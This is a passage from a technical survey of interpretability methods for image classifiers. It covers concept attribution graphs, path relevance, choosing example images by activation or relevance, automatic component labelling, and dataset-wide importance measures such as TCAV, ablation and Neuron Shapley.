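Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the output at position $i$, and $u_{it}$ is the amount of the later concept at that position. This alignment score replaces the class score. An attribution method divides it among the coefficients of the earlier concepts, and the edge's strength is the sum of an earlier concept's shares over all positions. The class therefore affects which concepts appear in the graph but not the strength of the edges between hidden layers. Because the cosine ignores length, an earlier concept that makes the later one stronger without changing its direction receives little attribution.

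Any attribution method can divide influence among the earlier concepts, so Kim and colleagues compared several using an interlayer version of the insertion and deletion tests. They deleted or restored the earlier concepts in order of their scores, reran the layers in between, and recorded the best alignment with the later concept at any position.

The tests used 100 ImageNet images and six layers of ResNet50. Integrated gradients gave the steepest fall in the deletion test and the fastest rise in the insertion test, ahead of Input×Gradient, DeepLIFT, LRP and SHAP. Its insertion curve sometimes went above 1, the level with all concepts present, because the concepts restored last weakened the alignment. Integrated gradients may have done well partly because it starts from coefficients of zero and the tests also set coefficients to zero. The result also comes from only one network.

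Kim and colleagues used the graph to trace how the network came to label a picture of a tiger cat "boxer", a breed of dog. One route started in the lower half of the picture and ran through concepts such as "striped feline face" and "striped feline legs" to "tiger cat". The other started in the upper half and ran through boxer-dog concepts to "boxer". The network had therefore detected the cat's features, but the evidence for a dog in the upper half outweighed them.

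They also traced an attack in which tiny changes to the pixels made the network label a border collie "sea slug", with final scores of 0.310 for sea slug and 0.00084 for border collie. The attack used a black-and-white stripe concept that had represented the dog's fur. This concept combined with a weak "sea-slug wrinkle" concept to produce a strong sea-slug concept in a later layer.

These accounts are plausible, but Kim and colleagues did not test them by ablating the routes, and they say they do not claim formal causal identification. For the tiger cat, an obvious check would be to remove the boxer concepts and see whether the label changes to "tiger cat".

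Another way to get edges is to make the network linear around one input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes both images and text. Its nodes are features from transcoders, networks trained to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from a few features. The method holds the attention patterns, ReLUs and normalisation factors at their values for that input, so one feature's effect on a later one is a simple product and doesn't require averaging gradients along a path. But the edges leave out any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), such graphs typically still take an output score as their final target.

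### Scoring whole paths

Starting from the most relevant channel in the last layer and following the strongest edge down at each step can miss the most important path through a graph. Suppose channel A has 60% of the relevance and gets it from four earlier channels, 15% each. Channel B has the other 40%, but 35 of those 40 percentage points come from a single earlier channel. The search would pick A and end with a path that carries 15% of the relevance, even though a path through B carries 35%.

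Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, point out that applying CRP layer by layer is a greedy search of this kind. They start with complete paths instead. A walk picks one neuron $n^{(l)}$ from every layer, from a pixel to an output, and its relevance is

$$R(n^{(0)},\dots,n^{(L)}) = R(n^{(L)})\prod_{l=1}^{L} R(n^{(l-1)}\mid n^{(l)})$$

Each factor $R(n^{(l-1)}\mid n^{(l)})$ is the share of relevance that a neuron passes to one of its inputs under the chosen LRP rule. The shares from each neuron add up to 1, and so do the relevances of all walks. The relevance of a set of neurons in one or more layers is the sum of the relevances of the walks that pass through the set in each of those layers. These relevances behave like joint probabilities, except that they can be negative.

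Existing scores are special cases of sums over walks. A channel's relevance for a class is the sum over all walks that pass through the channel and end at that class. In a CRP heatmap, each pixel's value includes only the walks that begin at that pixel. A backward pass with the right masks computes these sums without listing the walks.

For their main experiment, Xiong and colleagues scored pairs of channels in the last two convolutional layers of VGG-16 on 100 ImageNet images. They compared the scores with a measure based on ablation, the joint contribution:

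$$C = f - f_{\setminus A} - f_{\setminus B} + f_{\setminus A,B}$$

Here $f$ is the class score and $f_{\setminus A}$ is the score without channel A. Suppose ablating A lowers the score by 2 points and ablating B lowers it by 3. If ablating both also lowers it by 3, then all of A's effect passed through B, and $C$ is 2. If ablating both lowers it by 5, their effects were separate and $C$ is 0.

The table shows the correlation with the joint contribution. The digit network is small and fully connected, and the clusters are groups of positions with similar activations in an early and a late block of VGG-16.

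| Method | Neuron pairs, digit network | Channel pairs, VGG-16 | Cluster pairs, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Sum of the separate LRP relevances | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Ablating the whole set | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Sum of activations | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Joint relevance clearly performs best, but the alternatives were not designed to measure interactions. For example, two important channels with separate effects score highly both when their LRP relevances are summed and when the whole set is ablated, although their joint contribution is zero. The advantage of joint relevance is also much smaller for clusters.

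A correlation of 0.53 is probably good enough for finding candidate pairs. Each of the two layers has 512 channels, so ablating all 262,144 pairs would take that many forward passes per image. Joint relevance needs only one short backward pass per channel of the later layer, and a researcher could then check the top pairs by ablation. In the examples Xiong and colleagues show, the top pair for a bird focused on its head or eye, and the top pair for whales focused on the fins.

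Normalisation also makes scores comparable when inputs enter the network at different depths. Xiong and colleagues trained a network to read 100 inputs in sequence, where only the 80th determined the label. The 80th input got by far the highest relevance when shares were normalised. Under an LRP rule whose shares added up to more than 1, relevance grew at every step back through the sequence, so the earliest inputs wrongly appeared most important.

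Paths of different lengths are still hard to compare. Adding a layer to a path usually lowers its joint relevance, just as adding a condition lowers a joint probability, so a three-channel path tends to score below a two-channel one even if the longer path describes the computation better. Xiong and colleagues also define an additive version, which divides each walk's relevance equally among its neurons. This version could score whole circuits, but they leave a systematic study to future work.

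## Using example images to find what a component stands for

People come up with names like "red spot" and "animal on branch" by looking at example images, since the network's channels only have numbers. The name therefore depends largely on which images they see, and the most common way of choosing those images can lead to a misleading name.

### Ranking images by activation

The usual method, Activation Maximization, runs every image in a dataset through the network and keeps the few that activate the component most. A channel has one activation per position, so a researcher first has to reduce these to one number per image, usually the sum or the maximum:

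$$T^{\text{act}}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i z_i(x), \qquad T^{\text{act}}_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i z_i(x)$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the channel's activation at position $i$ on image $x$. The sum favours patterns that cover a large area, such as water, and the maximum favours a single strong response.

Choosing wrongly between the maximum and the sum can produce the wrong theme. Achtibat and colleagues describe a VGG-16 channel that matters most for classes such as "reef coral" and "scuba diver", but ranking images by the maximum returned mostly dog legs with long fur. Another channel matters most for bow ties and similar neckwear, but ranking by the sum returned round shapes and orange objects. It is hard to choose correctly because nobody knows the size of a component's pattern in advance.

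### Ranking images by relevance

Relevance Maximization, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced together with CRP, ranks the images by the component's relevance to a chosen output:

$$T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x\mid\theta), \qquad T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i R_i(x\mid\theta)$$

The condition $\theta$ specifies the output, such as the image's true class. The top images are now those where the component contributed most to that output.

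The two lists differ because later layers may not use a strong activation. Suppose a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2)$. On one image $a_1 = 5$ and $a_2 = 6$, so the neuron outputs 0 and passes no relevance back. On another image $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 1$, so the neuron outputs 1 and $a_1$ receives relevance. For $a_1$, the first image ranks higher by activation, but the second ranks higher by relevance.

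Activation and relevance had a correlation of 0.55 across images for one strongly activating neuron in a ResNet. In VGG-16, the top images by activation and the top images by relevance overlapped by less than 30% on average, even when both rankings used the sum. Switching between the sum and the maximum also changed the relevance lists less than the activation lists.

Choosing example images by relevance instead of activation can change what a channel appears to stand for. The images that most activate channel 350 in a late VGG-16 layer show brightly coloured cars and vegetables with a coarse pattern. But the three classes for which the channel is most relevant are "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile", so the network seems to use the coarse pattern mainly for reptile scales. The channel was the second most relevant in its layer on the top alligator image, with 5.1% of the total absolute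 relevance, but only the 27th on the ambulance image that activated it most, with 0.8%.

Images can also be ranked by relevance for one class at a time, which helps when those in the overall list seem unrelated. For one channel, the lists for "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen" show berries, stripes and the fleshy growths on a hen's head, all of which are red.

Even a well-chosen image contains many things besides the pattern. One top image for a red-orange channel shows a field of flowers, but the channel responded to a few pots near the bottom left corner. Achtibat and colleagues therefore crop each image to the region that can influence the most active neuron. They then compute a heatmap for the channel and black out the parts of the image where the heatmap is below 40% of its peak.

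They still recommend looking at both lists, because activation shows what can trigger a component and relevance shows which of those triggers the network uses.

### A watermark shared by several classes

The value of having both lists is clearest for filter 361, a channel in a late convolutional layer of a VGG-16. Achtibat and colleagues began with one ImageNet photograph of a safe. The ordinary heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the photograph had a watermark. They ranked the layer's filters by relevance inside that band, and filter 361 was among the top six.

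The images that most activated these filters showed thin white strokes, including spider webs and whiskers for filter 361, with no sign of a watermark. The images with the highest relevance mostly showed white lettering.

To test how much the prediction depended on the watermark, Achtibat and colleagues took the 20 filters with the most relevance in the band and set them to zero one after another. The filters had helped the prediction but were not decisive. They conclude that the network can recognise safes by other features. That is reasonable, but a watermark alone might still push an image towards "safe", since either cue may be enough when both are present. The test also can't show the effect of filter 361 alone, because they removed the filters cumulatively.

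The same kind of test gave a different result for the photograph of the man in "swimming trunks". Setting the filters for bare skin to zero quickly lowered the network's confidence, so the prediction did depend on them.

The final step was to start from the filter and look for other classes that relied on it. Filter 361 was also highly relevant for "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", and images from all these classes had similar watermarks. CRP heatmaps confirmed that the filter's relevance came from the letters. The lettering is thin and pale, which may be why nobody removed it when checking the dataset.

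However, filter 361 was also relevant for pumas, where it responds to whiskers, and for spider webs, where it responds to the web. "Watermark detector" would therefore be a poor name for it, and deleting it could harm predictions that use it legitimately. Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting its influence only for the affected classes.

### Four filters for buttons

The opposite problem arises when several components seem to deserve the same name. The four VGG-16 channels for buttons and keys, filters 7, 94, 357 and 446, came from a search for filters that activate in the same places. For filters $q$ and $p$, Achtibat and colleagues calculate

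$$\cos(\phi)_{qp} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in X_q} \frac{z^q(x)\cdot z^p(x)}{\lVert z^q(x)\rVert\,\lVert z^p(x)\rVert}, \qquad \rho_{qp} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos(\phi)_{qp} + \cos(\phi)_{pq}\big)$$

Here $X_q$ contains the $k = 40$ reference images for filter $q$, and $z^q(x)$ lists its activations at all positions on image $x$. A value near 1 means the two filters respond at nearly the same positions. Clustering the filters by $\rho$ put these four in one group, whose reference images also included roof shingles.

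The filters for round buttons (7 and 94) count for "remote control" and against "laptop", while the keyboard filter (357) does the opposite, and filter 446 matters little for either class. Merging these filters into one "button" component would shorten the explanation but hide these differences.

If filters 7 and 94 each added 2 points to the "remote control" score and filter 357 subtracted 3, the merged component would get a relevance of 1 and look almost unimportant. The explanation would no longer show the distinction the network uses to tell the two devices apart.

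Another group contains four filters for animal legs. Two respond to bright fur and two to dark fur, and each pair has one filter for long hair and one for short hair. Here too, a single name would hide differences that might matter for telling dog breeds apart.

### Automatic labels

Studying reference images for thousands of components takes a person a long time. *Network Dissection* (2017) automated the work of naming components by comparing their activation maps with Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to concepts such as colours, textures, objects and scenes.

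For each channel, the method picks a threshold that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed across the dataset, as the extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), explains. In a 14 by 14 channel, that is about one position per image on average. The method enlarges the activation map to the size of the concept masks and marks the area above the threshold. It then measures how well the marked area $M_k$ of channel $k$ matches the labelled area $L_c$ of concept $c$:

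$$\mathrm{IoU}(k,c) = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The concept with the highest ratio becomes the channel's label. According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), a channel counts as a detector if the ratio is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two areas of equal size exceed it if they share about 8% of their pixels.

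A channel can score badly because its concept is missing from Broden. Adding a concept takes a lot of work because the method needs images with pixel-level labels, as *CoSy* (2024) points out. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding unexpected spurious features.

SemanticLens avoids pixel labels by using a second model that already links pictures to words. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use a CLIP model, which turns both images and texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that can be compared directly. They take the images that activate a component most, crop them with CRP and average the embeddings of the crops:

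$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} F(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the set of $n$ crops and $F$ is the CLIP model. About 30 crops were enough for the average to settle on ImageNet. Each candidate label $t$ then gets the score

$$s(t) = \cos(\vartheta_t, \vartheta_k) - \cos(\vartheta_{\varnothing}, \vartheta_k)$$

where $\vartheta_t$ is the embedding of the label and $\vartheta_{\varnothing}$ is the embedding of an empty text. If the label "dog" has a similarity of 0.31 and the empty text has 0.22, the score is 0.09. The component gets the label with the highest score, or no label if none does better than the empty text.

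Researchers can use the same score to search for a concept. Dreyer and colleagues typed "watermark" and found neurons in a ResNet50 that respond to watermarks and other overlaid text. Researchers can search this way for any concept they suspect the model uses, without first finding a suspicious heatmap, as Achtibat and colleagues had to do to discover filter 361.

Components without a label can be just as useful. Some that mattered for the class "ox" matched nothing on the list of expected concepts. Their example images showed palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which tend to appear in the dataset's pictures of oxen. The method narrowed the search, but Dreyer and colleagues still had to look at the images to recognise the problem.

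SemanticLens selects its examples by activation, so its labels can have the same faults as other activation-based labels. Its label for channel 350, for instance, would probably mention cars but not reptiles.

### The clarity score

A label is of little use if the example images have nothing obvious in common. Dreyer and colleagues measure this with a clarity score, the average similarity between all pairs of crops:

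$$I_{\text{clarity}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

Here $v_i$ is the embedding of crop $i$. Suppose a component has two crops of cats and two of cars, and the similarity is 0.9 between crops of the same kind and 0.2 between a cat and a car. Two of the six pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and four have 0.2, so the clarity is 0.43. Four crops of cats would have a clarity of 0.9.

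Low clarity can also come from cluttered backgrounds or abstract concepts. Dreyer and colleagues therefore score polysemanticity separately, by splitting the crops into two clusters and measuring how different the clusters are.

In user studies with more than 218 participants, the scores correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. This is good evidence that clarity captures what people see in the examples, but it doesn't show that the component responds only to the theme they see, or that the network uses it.

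Components with similar example images can also have different roles. Dreyer and colleagues mention the stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish, which are similar in meaning but could have very different effects in a network that has to distinguish the two animals. The button filters are a real example of this.

Neurons in vision transformers had lower clarity than those in ResNets. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that this is because many transformers lack ReLUs, which makes it easier for one neuron to represent several concepts. Part of the gap might also come from how the images were cropped. CRP was not available for transformers, so the researchers cropped those images using enlarged activation maps, which can highlight the wrong part of an image.

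### When a token activates far from the evidence

Whole example images are often useless for interpreting the early layers of a vision transformer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that an early SAE feature may activate on a single patch, so the rest of the image is a distraction. Showing only the top patches solves this, but it can mislead in later layers. There, self-attention has mixed information from the whole image into every token, so the most active token may lie on a patch unrelated to the feature.

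Researchers named one feature in a CLIP model's image encoder "Despair". In one picture, the feature activates most on a patch of background floor, but the evidence for the feature is a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Someone who looked only at that patch would think the feature represented flooring.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, estimated how common this is by inspecting the first 100 SAE features in each layer of the encoder. The worst was layer 22, where the top patches did not match the evidence for about 14% of the features. Mismatches were rare before layer 9, and those they found all involved the class token, which has no position in the picture. The judgements were subjective, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, but they suggest that top patches are a reasonable guide to most features even in late layers.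 However, the patches alone are not enough to identify the exceptions.

Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation (CAFE), which Kim and colleagues developed from this work, scores how much each image patch contributed to a feature's activation. It starts from the activation $z_k(I)$ of feature $k$ on image $I$ and uses AttnLRP to pass relevance back through the SAE's encoder and then through the transformer, which gives each patch $p$ a score $A(p \mid z_k, I)$. Because the backward pass starts at the feature, the resulting map explains why the feature activated, but not whether it affected CLIP's output.

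Kim and colleagues checked the maps with a version of the insertion test that adds patches to a blank image and measures how quickly the feature's activation recovers. Adding patches in the order CAFE ranked them generally restored the activation faster than adding the most active patches first. AttnLRP worked best of the four attribution methods they tried, followed closely by integrated gradients. Han and colleagues had found a modest gain even for features whose activation is in the right place.

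The test shows that the chosen patches are enough to restore much of the activation, but not that the feature needs them, since other patches might also restore it. To test whether the feature needs them, a researcher would have to remove them from the full image. This is a reason to be careful with the word "causal", which Han and colleagues used for the maps. Kim and colleagues mostly call the maps "attributional".

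The most active patches for feature 14 in layer 22 seem to lie at random places, but the CAFE maps highlight three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Kim and colleagues named the feature "Three". Pictures of two or four similar objects would test this name well, because a feature that responds to small groups in general could produce some of the same maps.

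The "three" feature also shows a weakness of the clarity score. Round objects, dogs and a printed digit look so different that the feature would probably score low, even if it represents a single precise idea.

CAFE can also explain features of the class token, which have no top patch to show. One such feature combines evidence from green areas across the image. However, CAFE needs an extra backward pass for every feature on every image, whereas an activation ranking needs only forward passes.

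### What example images leave out

A component's most activating images show only its strongest responses, so they can hide weaker responses and whatever suppresses the component. In the bird classifier of Achtibat and colleagues, two first-layer filters respond most strongly to green, so judging by their top images, one would give them the same name. The weights show that one filter strongly suppresses red and the other suppresses blue. The filter that suppresses blue therefore also responds to yellow, and the relevance ranking showed that the network uses it to detect yellow feathers. Reading the weights directly is practical only in the first layer, where they apply to colours.

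The example images also depend on the dataset. When every picture shows a bird, the top images for a channel share beaks, feathers and often a species, so it is hard to tell which of these the channel responds to. Achtibat and colleagues added ImageNet pictures to the bird photographs, which made the "dots" and "red spot" channels behind the Northern Flicker prediction much easier to recognise. Even with a larger dataset, example images can't show that a channel responds to something none of the pictures contain.

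Example images also don't show whether other components carry the same information. Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens on a skin lesion classifier and labelled 40 of the 512 neurons in its next-to-last layer as responding to spurious features, such as rulers, plasters and reddish skin. After they removed all 40, adding a red tint to the images still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma lesions by more than 20%, so the remaining neurons must have carried much of the same cue. The classifier became much less sensitive to such artifacts only after they retrained it on images with artifacts added at random.

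## From single-image scores to class-wide and dataset-wide importance

A relevance score applies to one image, but many questions about a classifier, such as whether it relies on watermarks to recognise safes, concern thousands of images. To answer them, researchers combine a component's scores over many images into one number. Different ways of combining the scores can rank the same components in opposite orders.

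### Averaging components instead of pixels

The same pixel position can fall on a dog's eye in one photograph and on grass in the next. Averaging its relevance over a thousand dog photographs mixes eyes, grass and sofas, so the average heatmap would probably be a blur around the middle, where most photographers put the dog.

We can average a hidden component's relevance over images even when the feature it responds to appears in different places. If a channel responds to eyes, adding up its relevance over all positions gives one number for eyes in each image. In *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*, Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) use this kind of average to explain medical classifiers. Their encoder compresses each picture into ten numbers, which are the classifier's only input. They averaged the absolute relevance of each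 number over 200 pictures, balanced across the classes. For skin lesions, the number that controls lesion size stood out.

The average is meaningful only if the component stands for the same thing in every image, so polysemantic neurons are a problem. Comparing classes also requires components that the classes share. In *Decompose the Model*, for example, Kim and colleagues found a "bird chest" concept that contributed to both "house finch" and "junco". Summing over positions discards location, so if a watermark is always in the same corner, an average heatmap might reveal it more directly.

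### Four summaries of the same scores

Let $R_j(x)$ be the relevance of component $j$ for the correct class on image $x$. There are four common ways to summarise it over $n$ images:

- The signed mean, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_x R_j(x)$, is the component's average contribution. Positive and negative scores can cancel.
- The mean absolute value, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_x |R_j(x)|$, measures how much the component matters in either direction.
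- The share of images with a positive score ignores the size of the scores.
- The accuracy lost under ablation is the network's accuracy minus its accuracy without the component. It counts only the images where the ablation changes whether the label is correct.

This example has three components and four images. The last column is based on the assumptions that the correct class leads its nearest rival by 1 point on every image and that ablating a component reduces this lead by exactly the component's relevance.

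| Component | Relevance on the four images | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Share positive | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 100% | 0 points |
| B | 1.6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 25 points |
| C | 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0 | 2 | 50% | 50 points |

Components A and B have the same mean score, although A helps a little on every image and B helps a lot on one. C has the lowest signed mean but the highest mean absolute value. A ranks first by share of positive scores but last by accuracy lost.

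The drop in accuracy also depends on how confident the network was. If the correct class led by only 0.3 points, ablating A would change all four labels and lower accuracy by 100 percentage points, while the drops for B and C would stay the same. A would be the most important component by this measure, although its relevance has not changed.

These numbers also show why a dataset-wide score can't stand in for an explanation of one image, or the other way round.

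| Inference | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| B has a mean of 0.4, so it contributed to this prediction. | B contributed nothing on three of the four images. |
| C has a mean of 0, so it played no part in this prediction. | C changed the score by 2 points on every image. |
| C has the highest mean absolute value, so it supported this prediction. | C lowered the score on two images. |
| Ablating A costs no accuracy, so A did not contribute to this prediction. | A raised the score on every image. |
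| B is four times as relevant as A on the first image, so the network relies more on B for this class. | Their means are equal. |
| B has no relevance on the second image, so the network does not use B for this class. | B added 1.6 points on the first image. |

Some weaker inferences hold. If a component has a relevance of 1.6 on one image, the network uses it at least once. If its mean absolute relevance is zero, it had no relevance on any image in the sample, since absolute values can't cancel. A positive mean implies that at least one image has a positive score, but it doesn't identify which one.

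Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the mean absolute value also doesn't show whether a component raises or lowers a class's score. In their classifier for retina scans, one component mattered for both healthy eyes and one disease. They say signed scores for individual images are needed to tell whether the component separates those two classes from each other or from the rest.

A histogram of the individual scores would separate A, B and C. Researchers can also group images with similar relevances before averaging, which is the idea behind prototypes and mixture models. A simpler option is to count how often each component ranks first. In their 2023 comparison of concept methods, Fel and colleagues call this a concept's prevalence and define its reliability as the classifier's accuracy on the images where that concept ranks first.

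For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the samples. A concept for piles of round, yellow objects had a reliability of only 40%, so it was a poor basis for predicting "lemon". Prevalence has a limitation too, because it ignores concepts that come second. In the example above, C comes first on two images and A on the other two, so B has a prevalence of zero even though its mean is the same as A's.

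### TCAV scores

Class-level testing of concepts began with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which appeared online in late 2017 and at a conference in 2018. It starts from a concept activation vector $v_C$, such as the direction for "striped" in one layer. For each image $x$, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, calculate how fast the score $h_k$ of class $k$ rises as the layer's activations $f(x)$ move in that direction:

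$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ for which this sensitivity is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If adding a little of the "striped" concept would raise the "zebra" score on 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. Like the plain gradient, the TCAV score measures sensitivity rather than contribution, so a picture without stripes can count towards the 90.

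Even a random set of pictures produces a vector that may get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with different random pictures as the contrast. They keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

The test filters out meaningless vectors, but it can also reject a concept that matters. If the numbers in the four-image example were sensitivities, C would score 0.5 and fail, although it has the largest effect on every image. B would score 0.25, which looks like evidence against the class, even though B never lowers the class score. A would score 1, and so would a component with a sensitivity of 0.0004 on each image.

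Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the sensitivities as well as the sign. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a magnitude version, which averages $S_{C,k}(x)$ over the images. This would separate A from the component with tiny sensitivities, but A and B would tie again and C would get zero. The original version uses images labelled as the class, while the magnitude version uses images that the network predicts to be in the class, so a zebra that the network mistakes for a horse counts towards the zebra score only in the original.

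To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in them, varying the share of wrong captions from network to network. They then removed the captions and measured accuracy, which showed how much each network had relied on the picture. For cabs, all four relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores showed the same. For cucumbers, the TCAV score of the picture concept rose along with accuracy as the captions became less reliable. By contrast, 50 people who used heatmaps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more were right only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

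TCAV also gave useful results on networks where the correct importance of each concept wasn't known in advance. Two widely used ImageNet classifiers were sensitive to "red" for fire engines and to "female" for aprons. In a model that grades an eye disease from 0 to 4, a kind of aneurysm typical of grade 2 had a fairly high score for grade 1, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The score plausibly explains these errors as a group, but it doesn't show that aneurysms caused the error for any particular patient.

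### Units that matter for only a few classes

Ablation can also measure importance over a whole dataset, by switching off a unit for every image and counting the mistakes. (In these studies a "unit" is a neuron or a whole channel.) Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used this to test a common assumption, that units which respond to a single class are especially important. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

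$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activation on all the others. A unit that responds to only one class gets 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes gets 0.

They then set units to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images increased. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, ablating selective units increased the error no more than ablating others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units might harm performance, and that studying networks through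 such units could be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each class separately. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom".

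Both results are correct, because the overall accuracy loss is the average of the class losses when every class has the same number of test images. The losses for those two classes total 38 points, which adds about 0.1 points to the average over 365 classes. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points, which adds less than 0.14 points to the overall loss.

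This pattern was common in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, where more than half of the units each lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when ablated. More selective units tended to do more damage to their worst-hit class, so selectivity does help predict importance if we measure importance by class. The worst of hundreds of classes will always look somewhat bad by chance, especially on ImageNet, where each class had 50 test images and one extra mistake lowers accuracy by 2 points. However, Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions, which are subject to the same chance effects, and these did less damage to their worst-hit classes.

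In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) asked whether a few units were also enough to recognise a class. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier by how much each mattered for "ski resort". The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They measured class accuracy by how well the network told ski resorts from all other scenes in a balanced test, where guessing gives 50%.

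| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 most important units were therefore almost sufficient for this class, and without them the network could barely recognise it. Results for the other classes were similar. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on different images, so the result is not just due to choosing units that happened to matter in the test.

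A class-wide importance score describes the class, not any one photograph. The network might recognise a ski resort in summer from its houses and trees, without the snow unit. If ablating the snow unit changed the predicted label of 10 out of 100 photographs, it could also have lowered the scores of the other 90 without changing their labels.

### Neuron Shapley and interactions

Ranking units by ablating them one at a time overlooks units that can replace each other. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, address this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's reward among its members. Let $V(S)$ be the network's performance when only the filters in the set $S$ are working, and let $N$ be the set of all filters. The value of filter $i$ is

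$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

This is the improvement from adding filter $i$ to a set of other filters, averaged over all such sets, with equal weight for each set size. In the earlier network, a dog's head or its body is enough for a score of 1. Adding the head component to an empty network raises the score by 1, but adding it when the body component is already there doesn't change the score. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.5, even though ablating it alone has no effect.

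A neuron's Shapley value takes its interactions with other neurons into account but doesn't show what they are. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of two neurons that help if both are present or both absent, and do harm if only one is present. Suppose performance is 1 when they help and 0 when they do harm. Each neuron then lowers performance by 1 when it joins an empty network and raises it by 1 when it joins the other neuron, so its Shapley value is 0. Yet ablating either one from the full network would reduce performance from 1 to 0. Component C's large effects also canceled to zero, but over images rather than sets of neurons.

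Shapley values also add up over images, so if $V$ is accuracy on a dataset, a filter's value is exactly the average of its values on the individual images. This is convenient when, for instance, several hospitals can't share their images but can each report the values for them. It also means the dataset-wide value can't distinguish components like A and B.

A large network has too many sets of filters to compute the formula exactly. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimate it by removing filters in random orders and recording each drop in performance. They concentrate the sampling on filters that might belong in the top 100 and stop each run once performance has collapsed. In Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters, performance collapses after about a tenth of them are removed at random. The estimates therefore mostly reflect what filters do when the rest of the network is largely intact, and they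 would miss a filter that matters only when most others are gone.

The values were concentrated in very few filters. Removing the top 10 lowered Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Many of the critical filters were in early layers and responded to simple properties such as black or white, which nearly every later filter may depend on. These filters are important across the dataset, but knowing that one of them detected white does little to explain a particular prediction.

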